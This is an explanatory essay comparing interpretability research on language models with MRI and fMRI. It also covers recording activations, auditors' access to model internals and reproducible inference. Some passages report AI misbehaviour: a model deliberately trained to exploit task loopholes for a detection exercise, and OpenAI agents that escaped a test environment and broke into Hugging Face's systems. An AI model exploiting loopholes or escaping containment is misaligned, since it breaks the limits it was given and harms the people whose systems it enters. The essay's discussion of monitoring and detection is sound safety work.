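# Brain scans and neural network interpretability: where the comparison understates and where it overstates

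## What the brain-scan comparison claims

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining the values inside it. Researchers and journalists often describe it as an MRI or a brain scan for AI. The comparison gives newcomers a fair first picture of specialists looking inside a complicated system while it works. How far it holds beyond that depends on what a neural network contains and what an MRI scanner produces.

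### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The units in a layer are called neurons, after the brain cells they loosely resemble. An artificial neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.1, the neuron passes on 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the incoming numbers are instead 2 and 12, the total is −0.2 and the neuron passes on 0. The weights are the same in both cases. The 0.7 and the 0 are activations, the values a network computes while processing a particular input.

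A large language model such as Claude or GPT takes text as input. According to Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, software cuts the words into chunks called tokens and converts them to numbers, the numbers pass through the layers, and the final layer produces another token. (Strictly, the final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the software picks from the high scorers.) The new token is added to the text and the calculation runs again, many times a second, until there is a sentence or an essay.

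Training sets a neural network's weights without anyone choosing them by hand. It strengthens connections when the network's answers are right and weakens them when they are wrong, billions of times over, as the computer scientist David Bau explains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* (2026). The result is often billions of weights that work well together, with no document that explains why. Whoever runs the computer can see all the neurons, connections and activations, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* points out, but may still not know how the network reached its answer.

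Mechanistic interpretability, the more ambitious kind, aims to identify the computations themselves. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens it to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions that almost nobody can read, and a reverse engineer works backwards from those instructions. In this analogy, the network's weights are the instructions, although a network never had a readable original. Bau reduces the job to asking what information any pattern of activations contains and what the network uses that information for.

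*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, describes how a model answers a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Dallas, a pattern of activations that represents the city, and traced how it activates a feature for Texas. The Texas feature then combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". A connected set of features that carries out such a computation is called a circuit. At the time of the essay, researchers working by hand had found only a small number of circuits, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

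### Two kinds of MRI

The name "magnetic resonance imaging" (MRI) covers two quite different examinations. A structural MRI scan images tissue. The patient lies in a strong magnetic field, radio pulses disturb the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat, and the scanner measures the signals the nuclei give off as they settle. Grey matter, white matter, fluid and tumours give different signals, which a computer turns into a picture of the anatomy. A radiologist checks it for a growth, a bleed or a shrunken region. The picture would look much the same whether the patient was doing mental arithmetic or asleep.

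Functional MRI, or fMRI, tracks brain activity by taking images in quick succession. Researchers look for changes in blood oxygen, which are an indirect sign that neurons have been active. The coloured patches that "light up" in newspaper illustrations mark places where the fMRI signal differed between, say, listening to speech and lying in silence. Surgeons sometimes use fMRI to locate speech or movement areas before an operation, but it is mainly a research tool, whereas hospitals take structural scans every day.

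Brain scans can show structure or activity, and a neural network has a rough counterpart to each. Its weights are its structure, fixed once training ends, and its activations are its activity at a given moment. An "MRI for AI" could examine either one, and people who use the phrase seldom specify which. The parallel is weaker for structure, because a structural scan shows tissue but not which individual neurons connect or how strongly, while a network's weights are exactly that information.

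### Amodei's MRI

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and his April 2025 essay contains an unusually full version of the comparison. He wrote that Anthropic and the wider field had spent several years trying to create the analogue of an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of an AI model. He said this goal had often felt very distant, but recent results had persuaded him that it had a real chance of success.

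Later in the essay, Amodei describes a long-run aspiration to develop a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit to get past its safeguards. Developers would use it the way a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug and then orders another MRI to follow the treatment. This is a more modest aim than fully revealing the model's inner workings, since a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the patient's brain produces speech.

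In a footnote to this passage, Amodei says he wants interpretability to serve as an independent check on training, much as a teacher keeps the exam questions out of the lessons. He therefore warns developers against training a model directly on interpretability results, and even against consulting those results too often while they adjust the training, since each consultation leaks a little information about the test into the model. The medical comparison is weaker here, because repeated scans do not make a tumour harder to see.

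Amodei's "MRI" can also change the model it examines. Once researchers have found a feature, they can turn it up or down, which he describes as "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain". His example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model in which Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the bridge came up in unrelated conversations. A real MRI scanner only takes pictures. To stimulate a brain, doctors use other equipment, such as a magnetic coil held against the head or electrodes that a surgeon implants. The essay's "MRI" combines scanning and stimulation, and is more precise than the medical equipment for either.

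The essay contains both a prediction about interpretability and a less demanding company goal. Amodei would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability will within 5 to 10 years (roughly 2030 to 2035) be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He calls this a true "MRI for AI". The goal is for Anthropic to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", which requires only detection, and only of most problems. His reason for hurry was that AI systems with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before the period in his prediction.

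Amodei's evidence for diagnosis was an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in tasks, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is decent evidence that the tools can help an investigator who already knows there is something to find, but much weaker evidence that a routine scan would work on a model nobody has tampered with. Amodei thought the practice was too undeveloped for governments to require, and wrote that it was not even clear what a law should make companies do.

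### The comparison in use

The comparison to scanning is still used. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review ran a feature on scientists who study language models as if they were living things. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, a summary of that feature, likens Anthropic's tools for tracing a model's activity to "how doctors use MRIs to study brain activity". The phrase merges two kinds of MRI, since doctors mostly order scans that show tissue, and the kind that shows activity is used mostly by researchers. The summary also quotes Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, who calls the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. His claim is broader and probably safer, because biology includes dissection and experiment as well as imaging.

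By October 2026, the comparison had come to include continuous monitoring. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a future in which a near-perfect "brain scan" runs constantly while a model is in use, to catch deception or an attempt to break its safeguards. The essay explicitly makes this future conditional on someone solving interpretability, and adds a few lines later that the field is very far from that point.

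Researchers who compare interpretability to brain scans tend to imagine a brain that is more accessible than any real one. In the 2025 O'Reilly interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, says that if he could record every neuron in a person's brain, he would show the person videos of basketball, then football, then an apple, and see which part lit up each time. With Claude, his team runs a great deal of text through the model and notes which groups of neurons respond to basketball. To confirm the guess, they switch a group off and check whether Claude stops talking about basketball. The first step resembles an fMRI experiment, except that no scanner can record every neuron. The second resembles a laboratory experiment, which fits Ameisen's other comparison, to finding out how a mouse works.

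TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* expresses a similar reservation. It covers Anthropic research which found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, had begun to represent the rhyme word "rabbit" before it produced the first word of the second line. The article compares the researchers' tool to imaging a person's brain to see which parts light up, but qualifies the comparison in a parenthesis, because a brain scan gives only "the fuzziest picture" while the record of the network was exact.

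### Olah's list of advantages

Four years before Amodei's essay Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to establish mechanistic interpretability, had set out the contrast systematically. His note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) begins with the admission that he knows little about actual neuroscience, and with the remark that his own job sometimes strikes him as much the easier one. He gives six reasons:

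1. Researchers can record the response of every neuron to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and can go back later to the same unchanged neurons.
2. They have every connection and its strength, while a complete wiring map of a brain would still leave the strengths unknown.
3. Image networks reuse the same weights across the picture, so early vision in one well-studied network, InceptionV1, comes to about 1,000 distinct neurons, against about 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain.
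4. Starting from random noise, they can adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen neuron, and whatever appears in that image is there because it raised the activation.
5. They can silence a neuron, set it to a chosen value or edit a single connection.
6. Laboratories anywhere can study the identical network and build on one another's findings about a particular neuron.

He adds that the work harms no animals and needs no approval from an ethics board, though he thinks it is worth asking whether artificial networks might one day deserve moral concern.

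Olah compares neural network interpretability with neuroscience at its best, including optogenetics, which lets experimenters switch chosen neurons on and off with light. An MRI scanner can do far less, so interpretability's advantages over a brain scan are larger than the ones he lists.

Four of the six still hold for today's language models as they did for the image networks of 2021, at least for anyone who has the weights: full recording, known connection strengths, free intervention and a shared specimen. The other two were aids to understanding, and they help less with language models. A small team can study a thousand distinct neurons one at a time, but language models have vastly more. Researchers can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but no series of small steps leads from the word "cat" to the word "dog". Olah also wrote in 2021 that a patient researcher could read algorithms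 directly off the weights. When he and his colleagues moved to language models, Amodei recalls, they found that the great majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, which they attributed to superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons.

### Recording a system and understanding it

"Looking inside" a network can therefore mean two things. One is access, which covers how much of the internal state researchers can record (observability) and how freely they can change it (intervention). The other is readability, or how far they can turn the recorded values into true statements about what the network is computing. James Henry, a blogger who is not a full-time researcher, draws the same distinction in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026). Henry was responding to a speaker's claim, on a slide at a university event, that AIs are black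 boxes because nobody fully understands them. Henry objected that this combines two claims. Customers who send text to a company's server and get text back cannot look inside the network, but anyone who has the weights can. Nobody, with or without the weights, has finished understanding what is there.

Biology offers good reason to distinguish observing a network from understanding it. Henry gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had mapped its 302 neurons and their connections by the 1980s, but they still argue about what the wiring does. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) observes that neuroscientists have become far better at recording brain activity over the past decade but still lack a theory that links the activity of neurons to intelligent behaviour. Bau describes artificial networks as "an embarrassment of data". Neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful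 of neurons, while he can look at billions of signals within minutes, so his difficulty is making sense of them.

The brain-scan comparison can make a neural network seem much harder to observe and alter than it is, and also easier to interpret. It brings to mind a blurred, indirect view of an organ that the doctor leaves alone, so people underestimate how well researchers can observe a network and intervene in it. People probably also picture a specialist who can diagnose a disease from the image, which overstates how readable a network is if nobody can yet do the equivalent for one.

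On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay claiming that most neurons in modern language models have one main job and that the field had misread evidence that seemed to show their functions were hopelessly mixed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Both men can record every neuron they are arguing about, but they disagree about what counts as interpreting one.

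## What a scanner records and what a network recording contains

Several physical steps separate a neuron's firing from the number an fMRI scanner records, whereas a recording of an artificial network is a copy of the numbers the network computed.

### From neurons to voxels

Active neurons burn sugar with oxygen from the blood. The small vessels around them widen, usually bringing in more fresh blood than the neurons need. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use and blood flow separately in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. In the regions where the fMRI signal rose, oxygen use went up by about 3.1% and blood flow by 6.5%. Because of this surplus, the blood in an active region is richer in oxygen than at rest.

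The scanner can pick this up because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, becomes more magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. After each radio pulse, hydrogen nuclei produce a small voltage in the scanner's receiver coil (MacIntosh and Graham, 2013, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*). In grey matter, this voltage fades over roughly a twentieth of a second as the nuclei fall out of step with one another. Oxygen-poor blood distorts the magnetic field around it and makes the signal fade faster. When oxygen-rich blood replaces it, the signal lasts slightly longer and that part of the image is slightly brighter. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, short for "blood-oxygen-level-dependent". In the arithmetic experiment, it rose by 0.37%.

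To locate the signals, the scanner adds weak magnetic fields that vary across the head, so nuclei in different positions resonate at different frequencies. A fast scan takes about a tenth of a second for one slice of the brain and one to two seconds for a full set of slices. A computer then turns the signals into one number for each voxel, the smallest block of tissue in the image.

The blood responds much more slowly than the neurons. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, but the BOLD signal takes about five seconds to peak after a brief burst of activity, then ten seconds or more to settle. Scanning faster would mostly record the same slow response in more detail.

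A single voxel value also means little by itself. It has no physical unit, and a raw dataset is typically more noise than signal, according to Vértes, Rittman and colleagues (2016) in *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. A head movement of a millimetre can seriously disturb the measurement. Experimenters therefore compare conditions. In the typical session Robinson (2004) describes in *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a volunteer lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again.

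### How many neurons share a voxel

Robinson writes that the best machines of 2004 had voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 millimetres, about the size of a grain of rice, and that a typical brain held roughly 150,000 of them. Most published work was coarser. Nikos Logothetis's *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008) examined the 300 most-cited cognitive fMRI studies and found an average voxel of 55 cubic millimetres, six times as large. At that size a brain holds about 25,000 voxels. Turner's *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* (2016) gives the conventional resolution as about 3 millimetres and reports that 0.5 millimetres is possible with a 7-tesla magnet, which has more than twice the field strength of an ordinary hospital scanner.

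Published figures for neurons per voxel disagree, so it is safer to multiply neuron density by voxel volume. Logothetis gives an average density of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

| Voxel | Volume (mm³) | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm cube, at 7 tesla (Turner) | 0.125 | 2,500–3,750 |
| 1.5 × 1.5 × 4 mm (Robinson) | 9 | 180,000–270,000 |
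| 3 mm cube, conventional (Turner) | 27 | 540,000–810,000 |
| Average of 300 studies (Logothetis) | 55 | 1.1–1.65 million |

Logothetis gives 5.5 million neurons for the 55-cubic-millimetre voxel, which doesn't match his own figure for neuron density. He appears to have multiplied the voxel's volume by a count per area, since he also states that up to 100,000 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of the cortex's surface, and 55 times 100,000 is 5.5 million. His figures for the synapses and nerve fibres in the same voxel do match his densities. His shorter 2012 course text, *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, gives no number of neurons per voxel.

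Other published counts are either too low or too high. Robinson writes of "tens of thousands" of neurons, which might be right for the active ones but is low for everything in the voxel. Vértes and colleagues put one to two million "neurons and other cells" in a cubic millimetre, at least thirty times Logothetis's density of neurons. The other cells cannot plausibly account for the difference.

Many studies have coarser resolution than the table suggests, because researchers often blur their images before analysing them. Blurring suppresses noise and makes it easier to average across people whose brains are folded differently. According to Turner, researchers have long smoothed data taken at about 3 millimetres to a resolution of about 10. Stronger magnets improve resolution only up to a point, because in the most common kind of BOLD imaging much of the signal comes from veins that drain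 the active tissue. Turner puts the limit along the cortical surface at about 0.7 millimetres, the spacing of the main veins inside the cortex, so a 0.5-millimetre voxel is somewhat finer than the signal it contains.

### What the blood signal can hide

The blood signal often rises and falls with the firing of the pooled neurons, but not always, which makes pooling more of a problem. Logothetis describes experiments on monkeys in which the BOLD signal was undiminished in places where neurons had stopped firing. The neurons were still receiving input, which uses energy. He concludes that BOLD mainly reflects the input to a region and the activity circulating within it, rather than the region's output.

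Inhibition, in which neurons suppress one another's firing, adds to the ambiguity. In one experiment that Logothetis reviews, cats deaf in one ear heard a high tone through the other. Because of how their hearing pathway was wired, one group of cells received only inhibitory signals, yet the tissue there used more energy. An energy-based image could easily show such a region as active.

Experimenters can also mistake a change in attention for the effect they are studying. Researchers once used an illusion to look for human neurons that prefer a particular direction of movement. After people watch something drift one way, a still picture seems to drift the other way. The signal in a motion-sensitive area rose during the illusion, and the researchers took this as evidence of such neurons. When a later team gave volunteers a second visual task to keep their attention equal with and without the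 illusion, the difference in signal disappeared. Human brains may well have these neurons, as monkey brains do, but the original scans had not detected them.

Epp and colleagues tested the link between the BOLD signal and energy use across the whole cortex. In about 40% of the voxels whose BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. In one set of voxels, the relationship depended on the task. Recalling personal memories raised the BOLD signal by 0.32% and oxygen use by 3.54%. During arithmetic, the BOLD signal fell by 0.29% while oxygen use rose by 1.68%, because blood flow did not keep up with demand.

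The exact share is uncertain because the oxygen values are themselves MRI estimates and are noisy in single voxels. When the data were averaged over larger areas, rises in BOLD did accompany rises in oxygen use, and the mismatches were mostly where BOLD fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) supports this with a different measurement, the brain's uptake of sugar, which rose during a task in some regions where BOLD stayed flat or fell. Still, Turner notes wide agreement that fMRI is fairly reliable for locating changes in electrical activity. Those locations provide much less information than a record of what the neurons there were doing.

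### Electrodes and microscopes

Neuroscientists have much finer instruments than fMRI. An electrode thinner than a hair can record the electrical impulses of individual neurons directly, taking thousands of measurements a second. According to Logothetis, it can distinguish single cells right beside its tip, the combined firing of small groups within 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres, and slower electrical fluctuations from up to 3 millimetres away. Modern probes with many contacts record hundreds of neurons at once. Their sample is biased towards large, active neurons, and many cells near the probe may stay silent throughout an experiment. The electrode also has to be inserted into the brain, which in people usually happens only when a patient needs it for medical reasons, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures.

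Calcium imaging covers more cells. Biologists engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires, and film the glow through a microscope. In a young zebrafish, whose brain is transparent and has roughly 100,000 neurons, they have filmed most of the brain cell by cell, about once a second. This is the closest biological counterpart to a full network recording. But the glow is only a proxy for firing, and it lasts long enough to blur together impulses that follow each other quickly. It also doesn't measure the strength of the connections between cells. Human brains can't be filmed this way because they are opaque and their neurons don't make the protein.

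Finer resolution is not always better. Logothetis quotes the anatomist Valentino Braitenberg's remark that "it makes no sense to read a newspaper with a microscope". Logothetis thought that voxels of 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 millimetre, sampled every couple of seconds, might be about right for most questions about large systems such as memory or language.

### Copying a network's activations

Recording an artificial network requires no instrument beyond the computer that runs it. A researcher loads the weights, converts a prompt to tokens and starts the calculation. A few extra lines of code, called hooks, copy the numbers in each layer as the computer produces them. Copying does not disturb the network, and each copied value is the same number that the next step of the calculation uses, so there is no proxy, lag or measurement noise.

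Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights and dimensions Meta has published, is a convenient example. It has 80 layers, and each layer does two things with every token. A component called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a bank of 28,672 neurons processes the result. For one token, that makes

80 × 28,672 = 2,293,760 neuron activations.

A typical fMRI image, on Robinson's figure, has about 150,000 values, so the network recording has about fifteen times as many for each token.

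Besides neuron activations, a full recording includes the list of 8,192 numbers that carries each token's information from layer to layer, which adds 655,360 values per token across all the layers. It also includes the scores from each layer's 64 attention heads, which determine how much the current token draws on itself and on each earlier token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, produces about 2.6 billion of these scores and 2.3 billion neuron activations. The activations alone take up about 4.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. A ten-minute fMRI session with an image every two seconds produces 45 million voxel values, about a fiftieth of the number of neuron activations.

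The difference in resolution is larger than these totals suggest. A voxel the size of a grain of rice pools around 200,000 neurons. An equally coarse recording of Llama would reduce the entire model to about ten numbers per token, too few for researchers to find a feature for Dallas.

But recording everything in a network is easy partly because there is much less to record than in a brain. Robinson estimates that the human brain has 100 billion neurons, over 40,000 times the number in Llama. Each living neuron also has its own chemistry and branching structure, while an artificial one is a short formula.

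The researcher can also look up every weight in Llama, which gives the strength of each connection. Llama's neurons are a little more elaborate than the simple kind described earlier. Each one calculates two weighted sums of the 8,192 incoming numbers, adjusts one sum, multiplies the two together, and adds the result to the outgoing list through another 8,192 weights. That makes 24,576 weights per neuron. Logothetis's densities imply between 13,000 and 50,000 synapses per neuron in the cortex, which is broadly comparable.

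### Who can make the recording

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama and record it, given suitable hardware. At two bytes per weight, the model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary graphics card has. Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are closed, so only their developers can make the same kind of recording. Customers receive just the text and perhaps some of the probabilities the model gave to different words.

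Auditors call this black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the other extreme, white-box access, as access to all the activations, the weights and the architecture. It describes outsiders' access to the internals of the leading models as "currently highly limited". Developers still decide whether to grant such access.

Companies have a security reason for refusing access. An outsider who has a model's activations and gradients (calculations of how a small change to each internal value would alter the output) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, potentially even its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges this risk but suggests ways to reduce it. Evaluators could work on the company's premises, or send requests through an interface that returns the internal values while the weights stay on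 the company's servers. If the company is willing to record the activations, outsiders can study them without taking a copy of the weights.

How much an auditor gains from seeing a model's internals depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies in replies from Llama and three other open-weight models. They began with the text of the replies, then added the word probabilities, and then the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. The first hidden layer they added mattered most. For kinds of lie absent from the training data, access to more layers did not always improve the result. In another test, of whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals. These results weaken the case that every auditor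 needs a full recording. They also support giving lie detectors at least one hidden layer, which is more than customers of closed models receive.

Access was tightly restricted in the main outside investigation of 2026, even though it followed a serious incident. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not run it themselves to record its activations. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

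The companies promised more that autumn. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at a meeting with President Trump, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An employee's access could range from reading internal documents to loading the weights. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but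 said the details of what evaluators could see were not yet settled.

Limits on publication are a separate obstacle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports but routinely redacted confidential information. An evaluator could therefore have a complete recording of a closed model but be unable to share it with other researchers.

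## Running the same input again

Anyone who can record a neural network's activity can repeat the recording from the same starting state as often as they like. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, because every experience, including the experiment, changes it slightly.

### Why a brain never repeats a trial

If an animal sees the same film twice, a neuron in its visual system will often respond differently the second time. This is partly because the eyes rarely follow exactly the same path, but responses also vary when the animal cannot move. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analyses recordings of 154 neurons from 14 anaesthetised, paralysed cats that were shown repeated films. Some neurons responded in much the same way each time, while others varied a great deal. On a measure of how far single responses stray from their average,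 one neuron scored 0.31 and another 0.87.

*Neuronal Encoding of Texture in the Whisker Sensory Pathway* describes a way to separate variation in neural responses caused by whisker movement from variation that arises in the brain. The researchers had 100 trials for each texture, with four whisker sweeps in each, and all 400 sweeps differed in detail. They picked one trial and replayed its movements 100 times. Variation due to movement should disappear in the replay, so whatever remains must come from the brain.

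Much of the internal variation depends on what the brain was already doing. Neurons in the cortex are active even without a stimulus. As *Philosophy of the Spike* points out, a neuron is therefore almost never in the same state from one trial to the next, even if its anatomy hasn't changed. Random noise within single cells seems to matter less. According to *Where's the Noise?*, that noise is weak or absent under more realistic laboratory conditions, and it can't account for all the variation between trials.

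Earlier trials can also affect later ones. A recently active synapse may transmit more weakly for a while, and activity from one stimulus can persist into the next. To check for this, *Protocol for analyzing slow cortical dynamics in mouse neuronal recordings* compares gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds between stimuli. People also learn from trials, so a volunteer who works out 17 × 24 in a scanner may remember 408 the second time instead of calculating it again.

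Experimenters usually deal with this variation by averaging many trials. Averaging shows what the trials have in common but treats every difference as noise, including a real difference in how the volunteer did the sum. The amount of variation can itself be informative. Arazi, Gonen-Yaacovi and Dinstein (2017), in *The Magnitude of Trial-By-Trial Neural Variability Is Reproducible over Time*, recorded people's brain activity through scalp electrodes and found that each person's variability stayed much the same across tasks and sessions.

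### Resetting and copying a network

A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers questions. During a conversation, the software stores the text and some intermediate results that save it from repeating calculations. Once a researcher deletes these, nothing of the conversation remains. The researcher can therefore run the question about Dallas ten thousand times, and no run will be affected by fatigue or by memory of earlier runs.

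A commercial product can be harder to reset than the network inside it. A chatbot may save notes about a customer and add them to later prompts, and an AI agent may consult a web page that has changed since the last run. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the network then receives a different input even though the customer types the same request. To repeat such a run, a researcher needs the full input, including any saved notes and retrieved web content.

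The weights are a file, so researchers can also copy them, and every neuron has the same index in every copy. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah writes that he and his collaborators all know neuron 4c:447 in the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector. He could also recognise by eye which neurons a colleague at another institution had used in a picture posted on Twitter. Neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they study, because probes have to come out, animals die, volunteers go home and the neurons change.

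### Random choices in the output

Despite all this, a language model often gives different answers to the same question. The usual reason is deliberate. The software turns the network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities and draws one at random. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, token i has the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a 73% chance of being picked at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software normally picks the token with the highest score.

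Even the random draws are repeatable in principle. A formula generates these random-looking numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers.

Sampling is also less of a problem for interpretability than for customers. The network computes its activations for the prompt before any token is sampled, so sampling can change only the activations for the generated tokens. To compare those too, researchers can feed the network a saved answer instead of letting it write a new one.

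### Rounding and the order of addition

With random sampling switched off, identical prompts should produce identical answers, but on commercial servers they often don't. The cause is rounding. A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example (1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros):

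(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Double precision, the standard format for scientific computing, keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 1e20, the numbers it can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves it unchanged. In the second line, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The company also added up eight numbers whose true total was zero, shuffling them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

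A language model's calculations are mostly long sums, and the number of people using the server can change the way those sums are added up. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch to use their hardware efficiently. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor that has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the processor splits the sum between two of its units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to keep both units busy without splitting any sums, so each unit takes whole sums and adds the numbers from left to right.

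If a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, each sum of 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in two pairs, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000 and 4 + 4 makes 8, so the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller, but they occur throughout the network.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit. Many engineers had thought outputs varied because thousands of calculations run in parallel and the order of addition depends on which finishes first, but the test showed no such variation. The server was also repeatable if it received exactly the same set of requests. An individual customer doesn't control the other requests, so the effect looks random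 to them.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on that choice, so the texts diverge. Both birthplaces are correct, and a different text doesn't necessarily mean that the network has represented a different fact.

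The company then replaced the routines that do the sums with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a much smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the new routines, which the company had made little effort to optimise. Improving one of the routines reduced the time to 42 seconds.

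Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version of the idea for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and its rival vLLM now has a setting for it. But it can slow a busy server considerably. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to use the slower routines, and output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

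Later work in 2026 found faster methods. Gond and colleagues let the model generate tokens at full speed, recalculate them in batches of a fixed size, and go back if any differ, which most requests never require. Zhao and colleagues keep the standard routines and fill up small batches so that the size never changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix only the choices that depend on the batch. Their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the built-in repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also found that, with the standard software, the number of simultaneous requests changed the model's answer, not just its wording, on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

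### How exact a rerun can be

Most of these studies compared output, but interpretability researchers also need the internal values to repeat. Cankaya (2026) tested both in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, using ordinary software without special routines. He wanted inspectors to be able to check what an AI developer had run on its computers. His results were identical to the last bit as long as he didn't change the type of graphics processor, the software versions, the weight format, the division of work between processors or the batch size. Changing the individual card or the contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference.

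The one exception was that some models with weights compressed to small integers gave varying results. Cankaya traced the variation to a routine that added numbers in whatever order they arrived, and switching to a different routine for the same compressed weights removed it. This explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab rejected for ordinary language models, is therefore correct in a few cases.

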